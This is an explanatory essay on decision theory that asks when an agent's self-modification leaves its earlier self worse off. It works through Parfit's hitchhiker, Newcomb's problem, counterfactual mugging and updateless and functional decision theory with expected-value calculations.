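# Self-modification that leaves an agent's earlier self worse off, and why an agent may still choose it

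## What does it mean for a self-modification to leave an earlier self worse off?

In decision theory, self-modification is an act by which an agent changes how it will choose later. The agent may change its plan, its decision rule, or the goals that the rule serves. People do this slowly, by forming habits or changing their work, while a machine with access to its own code could do it instantly. Most such changes raise no difficulty, because the agent would have welcomed them beforehand. But an agent can also make a change on Tuesday, for what look like good reasons, that it would have given something up on Monday to prevent. Philosophers and decision theorists ask how this can happen to an agent that makes no mistake by its own standards, and whether Monday's judgement should matter on Tuesday. They use "earlier self" and "later self" to mean one agent at two times, with the beliefs, goals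 and options it has at each.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and that he stops the only other driver. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises the driver a large reward for taking him home. But he is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once home, he would only lose by paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night.

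Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to keep his promise and so get the ride, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. He has to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. On the self-interest theory that Parfit is examining, it would be irrational for him not to make that change if he can. But the same theory applies again once he is home. The new disposition then only makes him worse off, and if he could adopt it in the desert, he may be able to drop it afterwards.

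*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) changes the penalty from a cold night to death. The driver wants 1,000 dollars from a cash machine in town and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent counts death in the desert as a loss of 1,000,000. Suppose instead that the driver is right 90% of the time, and that the agent can edit itself in town so that it will not pay. The driver rescues the agent only if he predicts that it will pay. His prediction has to take any edits into account, so an agent that would edit itself this way counts as one that won't pay.

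Comparing the two kinds of agent requires their expected values. Parfit calculates expected value by multiplying each possible benefit and cost by its chance, then subtracting the costs from the benefits. Here rescue is worth 1,000,000 and death 0. An agent that pays reaches town nine times in ten and loses 1,000 when it does. An agent that edits itself reaches town only when the driver errs, and then pays nothing.

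- Payer: 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 899,100
- Self-editor: 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

In the desert, then, the agent would give up anything worth less than 799,100 to lose its power to edit. Both selves calculate correctly, but the one in town would use the power at once, since the ride is over and the edit saves it 1,000.

This happens even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. In the desert, paying has the higher expected value once he is right about 50.03% of the time. The choice of zero point doesn't matter either, because moving it shifts every total by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between the payer and the self-editor. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for example, sets death at −1,000,000 and a free ride at 0, so an agent with a 70% chance of dying in the desert, and nothing to pay if it survives, has an expected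 value of −700,000.

A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write it as a function from observations to actions and count the agent's memories among its observations. The agent's prior is its set of probabilities before some piece of evidence comes in, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. In the desert, an agent that will pay has a prior of 0.9 for reaching town, and once it is in town its posterior is 1. The two selves disagree because the earlier one uses the prior to compare whole policies, while the later one uses the posterior to compare the acts available to it.

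### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

The term "expected value" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters once somebody predicts what the agent will do. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates this. An agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has since gone, so the contents are fixed. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

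Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the value an agent should expect given that it performs them. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the predictor filled it, so the expected value of taking it alone is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that box B is empty, so the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes only box B.

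Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the value of what they would cause. Nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, taking only box B is worth *p* × 1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

The formulas differ in one place. In the notation that Fusco (2023) uses, with *A* for an act, *S* for a state of the world and *V* for value, they are

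$$\text{EDT:}\ \sum_S P(S\mid A)\,V(AS)\qquad\qquad \text{CDT:}\ \sum_S P_A(S)\,V(AS)$$

where *P*(*S* | *A*) is the probability of the state given the news that the agent does *A*. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, glosses the causal version as roughly the agent's confidence that an outcome would come about if it performed the act. Under both rules the probabilities vary with the option. For a causal theorist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that dependence has to be causal, and a merely evidential link doesn't count.

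Causal and evidential theorists both expect evidential agents to leave Newcomb's problem richer. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, and that a rational agent isn't to blame for facing poorer options. Meacham finds this reply weak because it shows that the causal view is consistent but won't persuade anyone who doesn't already hold it. The smoking lesion gives causal theorists a better argument. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that follows standard EDT gives up the pleasure of smoking to avoid bad news about a lesion it already has or lacks. Amended versions of EDT let the agent smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that those versions also lead it to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

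Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they are in town, so the hitchhiker's trouble is not another instance of this dispute. The causal agent refuses because paying would bring about no further benefit. The evidential agent already knows that it is in town, so paying would only give it the bad news that it is 1,000 dollars poorer. The town self differs from the desert self because it has new evidence, and both rules treat that evidence the same way.

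Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million before it chooses. They regard this problem as equivalent to the hitchhiker, yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. One explanation they offer is that refusing to pay seems immoral because it betrays someone who saved your life. To exclude this moral consideration, we can assume that the agent doesn't care about the driver.

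### Defining the loss

Call the desert time 0 and the town time 1. Let *P*₀ be the agent's probabilities at time 0 and *U*₀ its goals at that time, written as a number for each way *w* that things might turn out. The value of a policy π by the earlier self's lights is

$$V_0(\pi)=\sum_w P_0(w\mid\pi)\,U_0(w)$$

Suppose the agent will follow π if it leaves itself alone, and π′ if it makes a certain change at time 1. The change is worse by the earlier self's standards if *V*₀(π′) is lower than *V*₀(π), and the difference is the size of the loss. The bar in *P*₀(*w* | π) stands for whichever kind of dependence the earlier self's decision rule uses. For the hitchhiker, the choice of rule makes no difference at time 0. The driver hasn't looked at the agent yet, so the agent's policy is both evidence about the rescue and a cause of it. The definition doesn't use the later self's probabilities or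 goals, so a loss in this sense doesn't by itself show that the later self has done anything wrong.

Comparing policies can also account for the edit itself. Demski and colleagues pair each policy that contains self-modifications with an "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without any. The two policies have equal value if the world responds only to the agent's outward behaviour. The driver fits that condition, because he loses the same 1,000 dollars whether the agent edits itself and then refuses, or just refuses.

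A loss also has to be measured against a baseline. This could be no change at all, or it could be the best change the earlier self would have made if the choice had been its own. The second baseline is more demanding, so a modification can be better than no change and still fall short of it. Suppose Parfit's traveller starts out unwilling to pay, in the case with the 90% driver and the million-dollar rescue. With no change, his expected value is $100,000. The best edit he could make in the desert turns him into someone who pays exactly $1,000, which raises his expected value to $899,100. But he puts off the edit until the driver pulls up, and by then he has grown fond of the driver and makes himself into someone who will pay $5,000. To his earlier self, that is worth 0.9 × $995,000 = $895,500, which is $795,500 better than no change and $3,600 worse than the edit he would have made in the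 desert.

The stricter benchmark is close to what Demski and colleagues mean by trust. In their usage, one moment of an agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. They add that such a claim only makes sense relative to a specific range of possible modifications. The earlier self's loss is also relative to such a range. An earlier self that can only leave its successor alone or disable it will tolerate much that it would correct if it could make finer changes.

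Neither benchmark depends on how things happen to turn out. The payer had the better policy, even though one payer in ten dies in the desert because the driver wrongly judges them dishonest, and one self-editor in ten rides to town for free. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* gives an extreme example, adapted from a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor has put a live bomb in the left of two transparent boxes if he foresaw that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right one. Taking the right box means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. An agent whose policy is to take the left box even if it holds a bomb will almost certainly find it empty and avoid the cleaning. Judged in advance, that policy is better unless burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times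 as bad as the cleaning.

Suppose that such an agent does find a bomb in the left box. Its earlier self judged the policy to be good, but the agent has been very unlucky. If it edits itself on the spot and takes the right box, it saves its life, but the edit still counts as a loss in the sense just defined. Many people find it absurd to say that the agent should take the left box and burn. They may well be right, but they are disputing whether the earlier self's expectation should govern the later choice, not what the earlier self expected.

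Losses also differ in whether the earlier self experiences them, as the hitchhiker does. From the desert self's point of view, the edit saves 900 in expected payments but lowers the expected value of rescue by 800,000. The agent bears that entire loss before it edits anything, because the driver foresaw the edit. If the driver instead guessed by tossing a coin, the loss would disappear. The payer would expect 499,500 and the self-editor 500,000, so the desert self would have no reason to object to the edit.

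The hitchhiker's case differs from that of a woman who resolves at thirty to leave her savings to a botanical garden, then drops the goal at sixty and buys a boat. Nobody foresaw the change, and it had no effect on her life in her thirties. At thirty she would have considered the boat a waste, so the change is a loss by her standards then, but only in how she would have judged a future she had not yet reached. If the garden's director had foreseen the boat and refused her a seat on the board, she would have suffered a loss at the time. Both losses fit the phrase "worse for the earlier self", so they are easy to confuse. An argument that an agent open to such changes ends up with less than it could have had applies to the hitchhiker and to the woman refused a board seat, but not to the woman whose change of heart nobody foresaw.

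### When the two selves cannot disagree

One can prove that no such loss occurs in a large class of cases. Suppose that between time 0 and time 1 the agent learns which of several possible observations is true. Call each possible observation, together with everything that might follow it, a branch. The selves at time 0 and time 1 both maximise expected value and agree about what depends on what. Assume also the following.

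1. The agent's goals stay fixed.
2. The agent changes its beliefs by conditioning, so that after observing *e* its probabilities are its old ones given *e*.
3. Nothing outside a branch depends on what the agent would do in that branch. This covers both the chance of reaching each branch and the value of the other branches.
4. The earlier self foresaw every possible observation and every available act, and both selves compute correctly.

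Write *V*(*a* | *e*) for the expected value of doing *a* after observing *e*. Then the earlier self's value for a policy is a sum with one term for each branch:

$$V_0(\pi)=\sum_e P(e)\,V(\pi(e)\mid e)$$

Suppose that the agent arrives in branch *e*\*, where its policy prescribes *a*, and finds that *b* is better by its posterior. It changes itself so as to do *b*. Here *a* and *b* can each stand for a whole course of conduct, so *b* may be a rewrite of the agent's decision rule along with everything that the agent goes on to do because of it. By the third assumption every other term in the sum stays as it was, and

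$$V_0(\pi')-V_0(\pi)=P(e^*)\,\big[V(b\mid e^*)-V(a\mid e^*)\big]>0$$

The bracket is positive because the later self prefers *b*, and *P*(*e*\*) is positive because the earlier self foresaw the branch, so the change is also better by the prior. The earlier self's gain is the later self's gain multiplied by the probability of reaching that branch. The stricter benchmark is no problem either, because the earlier self would maximize the whole sum by picking the best act in each branch, which is the act a later self in that branch picks anyway.

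Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, illustrates it with an urn of 90 amber, blue and green balls, from which the agent will draw one. If the ball is green, the agent receives a fixed prize. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't green, then bets on amber or blue and wins 1 if correct. If the urn holds 40 amber, 20 blue and 30 green balls, an agent who hears "not green" gives amber a probability of 2/3 and blue 1/3, so it prefers amber, which has an expected prize 1/3 higher. Before the draw, the probability of "not green" was 2/3, so the agent preferred the plan to bet on amber by 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which matches the 20 extra amber balls out of 90. The prize for green doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same under either plan.

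The result's conditions are more than convenient assumptions. In the case of conditioning, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* gives a converse for expected-utility agents. If such an agent updates by adopting new probabilities after each event, dynamic consistency requires those probabilities to be the ones that conditioning would yield. An agent that revises its beliefs in some other way will face choices in which its earlier self objects.

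An agent's earlier and later selves can also disagree if it doesn't maximize expected value, even when its goals stay the same and it foresaw everything. Siniscalchi changes the urn so that the agent knows only that 30 of the 90 balls are amber, and supposes that it judges every bet by the worst odds it cannot rule out. A green ball pays 1 whichever color the agent bets on. Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan to bet on blue, because blue and green together make up exactly 60 balls, whereas amber and green together might make up only 30. After hearing that the ball is not green, it prefers to bet on amber, because there might be no blue balls at all.

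The hitchhiker maximises expected value, so its conflict must come from something else. Its problem has two branches, town and desert, and the proof fails at the step which assumes that every other term "stays as it was". When the agent edits itself instead of paying, the chance of reaching town falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Demski and colleagues, who split expected value into branches in the same way, identify two ways an act in one branch can matter in another. It can change the probabilities of the branches, as it does for the hitchhiker, or it can change what happens in a branch that the agent is not in. The second effect occurs in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor pays out after one result of a coin toss according to what the agent would have done after the other. If both effects are negligible, an agent that chooses by its prior acts just as it would after updating.

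The town self can accept all of this, including that agents like it mostly die in the desert, and still point out that it survived. Galanis (2021) describes a property called consequentialism, on which later preferences take no account of past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. Standard expected-utility agents have this property. It does them no harm in the urn case, because the branches they ignore would have cancelled out of the comparison anyway, but the branch that the hitchhiker ignores would not cancel.

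Newcomb's problem breaks the proof at a different point, and only for a causal decision theorist. Before the prediction, such an agent sees its own policy as a cause of what the predictor will put in box B. It values one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, so it would gladly make itself unable to take both boxes. After the prediction, it treats the contents of box B as beyond its influence and prefers two boxes by 1,000. Its goals are the same, and it has learned only that the prediction has been made. The proof used one function *V* for both selves, but these selves don't share one, because they disagree about what depends on the choice. An evidential agent doesn't have this problem when box B is opaque, because it values the two options at 990,000 and 11,000 both before and after the prediction.

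So when an expected-value maximiser makes a change that its earlier self would have wanted to prevent, either one of the four assumptions has failed or the two selves disagree about what depends on the choice. The two selves value the same outcome differently if the agent has given up a goal or if each self favours its own moment. If other people respond to what the agent would do, the value of one branch can depend on what the agent would do in another, so evidence about which branch it is in can make the later self disagree with the earlier one. If the later self has an idea that the earlier self lacked, it is in a branch that the prior didn't include, so there is no *P*(*e*) to multiply by. When a causal decision theorist faces a predictor, the selves can disagree even if all four assumptions hold, because the passage of time alone can change what the agent thinks depends on its choice.

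## How can learning a fact turn an agent against its earlier plan?

In the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, an agent turns against its plan as soon as it learns how a coin landed. A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, she works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so, she gives it $1,000. The deal happens only once, so the agent can't profit from a reputation for paying. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem with a $10,000 prize and with heads and tails swapped.

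Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, while refusing is worth $0. Once the agent has seen heads, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The agent's goals have not changed, it foresaw both results, and it has calculated correctly and conditioned on what it saw.

The payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, so the assumption that nothing outside a branch depends on the agent's choice in that branch fails. If the agent switches from paying to refusing, the heads term in the earlier self's sum rises by 0.5 × 100 = 50, but the tails term falls by 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The earlier self therefore sees a net loss of 450, while the later self, which has learned that the coin landed heads, sees a gain of 100.

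Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If she is right with probability *q* whatever the agent's policy, an agent that pays expects 500*q* − 50 and one that refuses expects 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better if *q* is above 0.55.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. A company sells $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Other readers objected that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you weren't the sort of person to repay him. The second objection matters more here, because if Bob would have given you the prize anyway, refusing to repay him takes nothing away from the branch in which the ticket wins, so your earlier self has no selfish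 reason to object.

Whether an agent would agree in advance to pay the predictor depends on its decision rule and on when it gets the chance. In the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the predictor scans the agent and runs a copy of it. An evidential agent will commit at any time before it sees the coin, because it treats its decision as evidence of what the copy does. A causal agent will commit only before the scan, since nothing it does afterwards can affect the copy. In what follows, the earlier self chooses before the scan, when both rules favour agreeing to pay.

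### Freezing one's beliefs

Suppose there are two muggings on the same terms, one with a penny and one with a dime. The penny has landed heads, and the predictor is waiting for the agent to pay her $100. She hasn't yet tossed the dime or made her prediction about it. At this moment, the agent first gains the power to rewrite itself.

If the agent doesn't modify itself, it will refuse to pay in the penny game now, and it will refuse again in the dime game if the dime lands heads. It can foresee the second refusal and would like to prevent it. One way is to freeze its beliefs, so that its current probabilities govern all its later choices. It is now certain that the penny landed heads but gives the dime a 50% chance of heads, so with frozen beliefs it will pay in the dime game and keep its money in the penny game.

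| What the agent does on heads | Value before either toss | Value after the penny lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in both games | $900 | $350 |
| Pays only in the dime game | $450 | $450 |
| Pays only in the penny game | $450 | −$100 |
| Pays in neither game | $0 | $0 |

Both selves value the freeze at $450 more than no change. But the earlier self would have frozen the agent's beliefs before the penny landed, and by its estimate the agent lost the other $450 by not doing so. The later self doesn't regard that $450 as a loss, because the agent would have to hand over $100 for nothing to recover it.

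The shortfall grows with delay. If there are *N* such games and the agent freezes its beliefs after seeing *n* of the coins, the earlier self values the result at 450(*N* − *n*). Yet the agent makes no mistake when it freezes them, since it secures the deal in every game whose coin it hasn't seen and gives up only the deals whose coins it has. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* discusses such agents as "Son of EDT", the agent that an evidential decision theorist would turn itself into, given everything it knows at the time. Such an agent should succeed in the prediction games it anticipated, and in the post's view that is arguably all one can reasonably ask.

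In a slightly different case, the same freeze is worse than no self-modification. Suppose the earlier self could rewrite the agent and left it a plan to pay in both games, but didn't lock the plan. The penny lands heads. The agent compares $350 with $450, deletes the part of the plan about the penny, and keeps the part about the dime. It is then identical to the agent in the table that froze its beliefs. But without the edit it would have paid in both games, so by the earlier self's estimate, the edit loses $450. In a single game with a plan to pay, the edit lowers the policy's value from $450 to $0.

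A plan the agent can later delete may never have been worth much to its earlier self. If the predictor can foresee the deletion, she treats the agent as a refuser in the penny game from the start, and it would have received nothing on tails. Nesov mentions a remedy in which the agent signs a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it doesn't pay. On heads it then pays, because it would rather lose $100 than $1,000. But it can only sign such a contract if it hears about the game before the toss.

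### Bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox

Evidence can turn an evidential agent against its plan even when, unlike in the mugging, nobody rewards the agent for a disposition. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) imagines an agent that bets on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. With no other information, backing the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 a game, and backing the Red Sox is worth −$0.70.

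Before each bet, however, a perfect predictor truthfully tells the agent whether it will win or lose, without naming either team. If the agent hears that it will win, a Yankees bet brings $1 and a Red Sox bet brings $2, so an evidential agent bets on the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, a Yankees bet costs $2 and a Red Sox bet costs $1, so it bets on the Red Sox again. Over ten games it can expect one win and nine losses, for a net loss of $7. If it had always bet on the Yankees, it could have expected a net gain of $7.

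The branches here are the two announcements. Switching to the Red Sox improves the result by $1 in each branch, but it cuts the chance of hearing good news from 90% to 10%, so overall the agent is $1.40 worse off per game. The agent knows all this beforehand. As Meacham points out, an evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to the Yankees before the predictor spoke. It would also pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing the announcement. The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but deny that his own example, Newcomb's problem, proves the point.

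A causal agent backs the Yankees every time. It weighs each bet by the probability that the Yankees will win, which its bet can't affect, and it ignores the announcement. As Arntzenius notes in a footnote, this assumes that the agent has no opinion about which bet it will place. If it were sure that it would back the Yankees and then learned that it was about to lose, it would conclude that the Red Sox were about to win.

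Arntzenius traces the evidential agent's trouble to its violation of a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. If an agent does nothing between today and tomorrow except condition on new evidence, the value it gives an act today should equal the value it expects to give that act tomorrow. Such an agent's probability for a plain fact always equals the probability it expects to have tomorrow, but its probability for a fact given an act may not. Suppose an evidential agent expects to back the Red Sox. Its probability of winning, given a Yankees bet, is 0.9. After the announcement, that probability will be 1 or 0, and the agent expects it to average 0.1 because it thinks it has only a one in ten chance of hearing that it will win. EDT uses conditional probabilities like this one to value acts, so the agent can foresee that its preferences will reverse.

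He argues for the principle on the grounds that we ought to trust people who know more than we do. Suppose a friend started out with your beliefs and goals and has since learned something that he can't tell you, though he can advise you how to act. Surely you should take his advice, and your future self is in the same position as that friend.

The analogy works less well for the mugging. A friend who has seen the coin land heads, and who cares only about your money, will tell you to refuse. If you always take his advice, the predictor will know it, and you will get nothing on tails. You would be $450 better off on average if you ignored him. Trusting a better-informed adviser is a good policy if your readiness to trust him affects only the act he advises, but in the mugging it also affects whether the predictor pays you on tails.

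### Choosing by the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to remove conflicts of this sort. An updateless agent asks which policy is best by its prior, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it has observed. Let *E* be the expected value by the prior *p*, *u* the agent's utility, *o* its observation, *a* an act and π a policy. Then the evidential rule and two versions of Dai's rule choose as follows:

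$$\text{EDT:}\ \arg\max_a E_p(u\mid o,a)\qquad \text{UDT 1.0:}\ \arg\max_a E_p(u\mid \pi(o)=a)\qquad \text{UDT 1.1:}\ \arg\max_\pi E_p(u\mid \pi)$$

An evidential agent averages only over the worlds in which it observes *o*. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 averages over all the worlds in its prior and considers what would happen if it did *a* whenever it observed *o*. Under UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all observations together. Both versions pay in the mugging without having promised to, because a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of $450 under the prior. They bet on the Yankees for the same reason. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* adds that such an agent also pays the driver who rescued it from the desert and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

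The same reasoning favours carrying out threats, as the LessWrong entry explains. Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. He steals a small sum anyway. After updating on the theft, Alice expects that chasing him would leave her worse off, so an updateful Alice lets it go. If Bob can predict this, he has no reason to fear her. An updateless Alice goes after him, provided that people rarely steal from someone with her policy, so that she seldom has to chase anyone. Standard game theory excludes equilibria that depend on threats like hers, because it requires each player's plan to be rational from every point in the game onwards.

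Despite its name, an updateless agent responds to evidence, because its policy assigns acts to observations. If it sees rain, it takes its umbrella. Demski and colleagues use a version of the mugging to show how much evidence such an agent acts on. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses first. Since the prize is ten times the payment, paying is the better policy if the chance of heads on the real toss is below 10/11.

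Suppose twenty practice tosses all land heads, which puts the chance of heads at 21/22. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after exactly those tosses, the updateless agent refuses to pay, because paying has an expected value of −$50. It would pay if eighteen of the twenty tosses had landed heads, because the expected value would then be +$50.

But on tails, the predictor might instead award the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it could have seen. In that case the updateless agent pays even after twenty heads, because each percentage point of probability that it refuses saves it at most $1 and costs it $5 in expected prizes. Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent behaves as if it had updated on only the information the predictor takes into account when she considers what it would have done.

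Dai himself found a defect in UDT 1.0. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but will pay nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses its response to heads separately, so it has to guess what it would do on tails. If it thinks the chance that it would ask for $20 on tails is less than one in three, it asks for $10 on heads, and the same guess can lead it to ask for $10 on tails. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and asks for $20 in both cases. An agent using the older rule might therefore want to replace it with the newer one. Demski and colleagues have proved theorems about when an updateless agent would not want to replace its rule.

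### An agent that learns which clone it is

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, ranks acts by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced them everywhere it runs. FDT was meant to make this sort of self-modification unnecessary. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example in which FDT, as first published, fails to do so.

Someone clones a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a prison guard and the other an inmate. Each copy learns its role, and then they play a prisoner's dilemma without being able to communicate. Each cell lists the inmate's payoff first.

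| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In the published formula, an FDT agent considers what would happen if its procedure gave a different output for its own observation history. The guard and the inmate have different histories, so the formula treats their outputs as two separate variables. Even if both outputs come from a shared computation, the guard imagines changing its own output while the inmate's stays fixed. So the guard defects, because it gets 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects, which leaves the guard with 0 and the inmate with −1.

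Before the cloning, the agent has an even chance of each role, so a policy of cooperating in both roles is worth 3.5, while defecting in both is worth −0.5. An FDT agent that knew what was coming would therefore modify itself to choose whole policies, as a UDT 1.1 agent does. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they object to CDT on the grounds that, by its own standards, agents should abandon it as soon as they can.

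The objection applies to the formula but not to the idea behind it. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT chooses policies, and the post now acknowledges that this version escapes the problem. The post also suggests that the published version would fail even if the guard assessed outcomes by its prior, but the payoffs don't support this. If the guard still gives each role a probability of one half and the inmate cooperates, the guard averages 3.5 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If the inmate defects, the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Cooperating is better either way, even if the guard believes the two choices are unrelated. The clones defect because each has learned which one it is and now counts only its own payoff.

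### The later self's reason, and the updateless reply

The later self has reason to abandon the plan because it knows which world it is in. The $450 was an average over two possibilities, and the agent needed the average only because it didn't know which was real. Now it knows, and in the real one paying the $100 gains it nothing. Arntzenius takes this side on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He calls people who leave the smaller sum behind insane and denies that their greater wealth is a sign of rationality.

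One reply to the later self is that it may not know whether it is real or simulated. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation to find out what the agent would do on heads, but only when the coin has landed tails. The simulated agent sees heads too, so an agent that sees heads might give even odds to being real or simulated. Paying costs $100 if it is real and earns the real agent $1,000 if it is simulated. Provided that it cares about the real agent's money, paying is again worth $450 on average, and even an updateful agent pays. But if the predictor instead reads the agent's code or knows its character well, there is no simulated agent, and the later self's reason not to pay still holds.

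The updateless reply accepts that the coin landed heads. One of Nesov's readers explained it by imagining that the coin had landed tails. The predictor tells you that she would have given you a fortune, but she worked out that you would have refused to pay her on heads. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, and the only way to be that kind of person is to pay when she asks. Another reader answered that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and you have lost. That is correct by the posterior, so the disagreement is about whether the prior should still affect your choice once the evidence is in, which arithmetic can't settle.

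The case for updatelessness looks stronger in a symmetric version of the game. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and she gives $1,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. After seeing heads, an agent that treats its response to tails as already settled still gains $100 by refusing. Bad luck doesn't explain the result, because agents that reason this way get nothing however the coin lands.

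However, an updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its prior. Another reader of Nesov's post invented a rival predictor who rewards people for being the sort who would refuse the original one. Suppose the rival also pays $1,000, and let *p* be the chance of meeting the rival instead of the original predictor. A policy of paying is worth 450(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000*p*, so refusing is better once *p* exceeds 9/29, or about 31%. An agent whose prior made the rival that likely would refuse the original predictor even after meeting it. Most priors would give the rival far less weight, but the agent can't use what it has since learned about which predictor is really there.

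Its supporters also disagree about how old the governing prior should be. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism*, the strictest view puts it before the agent existed, in case others reasoned about the agent's code when deciding whether to build it. Such a prior would include almost no knowledge of the actual universe. One objection in the post is that an agent governed by it could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong, even about mathematics. A more recent prior contains fewer such errors, but the agent then gives up every deal already settled when it froze its beliefs.

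*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a case where the agent can't avoid this choice. The predictor keeps returning and appeals to the same coin toss each time. By the original prior, paying is worth $450 on every visit, so an updateless agent hands over $100 each time. After a hundred visits, it has lost $10,000 on a coin that it saw land heads at the start. An agent that eventually acts on everything it learns will stop paying at some point, and its earlier self would count each refusal as an expected loss of $450.

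## Why would a causal decision theorist rewrite itself and still ignore predictions already made?

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can turn against its earlier plan once the predictor has made her prediction, even without seeing a coin land or learning anything else about its luck. Before she examines it, the agent would gladly make itself take one box. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He means a strong kind of commitment, in which the agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

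Yudkowsky and Soares show why the timing matters by offering a causal agent two such commitments. The first makes it take a single box and takes effect before the predictor examines it. The second makes it give up smoking in the lesion problem and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first because it raises the chance of a million dollars, but rejects the second because giving up smoking has no effect on the lesion.

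After the prediction, the agent will pay to remove a restraint it earlier paid for. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a causal agent that knows a predictor is coming pays $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it touches box A, and would have paid $100,000. Once the prediction has been made, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It accepts, because it can then take the $1,000 in box A. It does this even if it believes that the predictor foresaw everything and left box B empty.

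Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a version without a predictor. Someone is about to copy a causal agent and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent cares only about its own payoff. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1.

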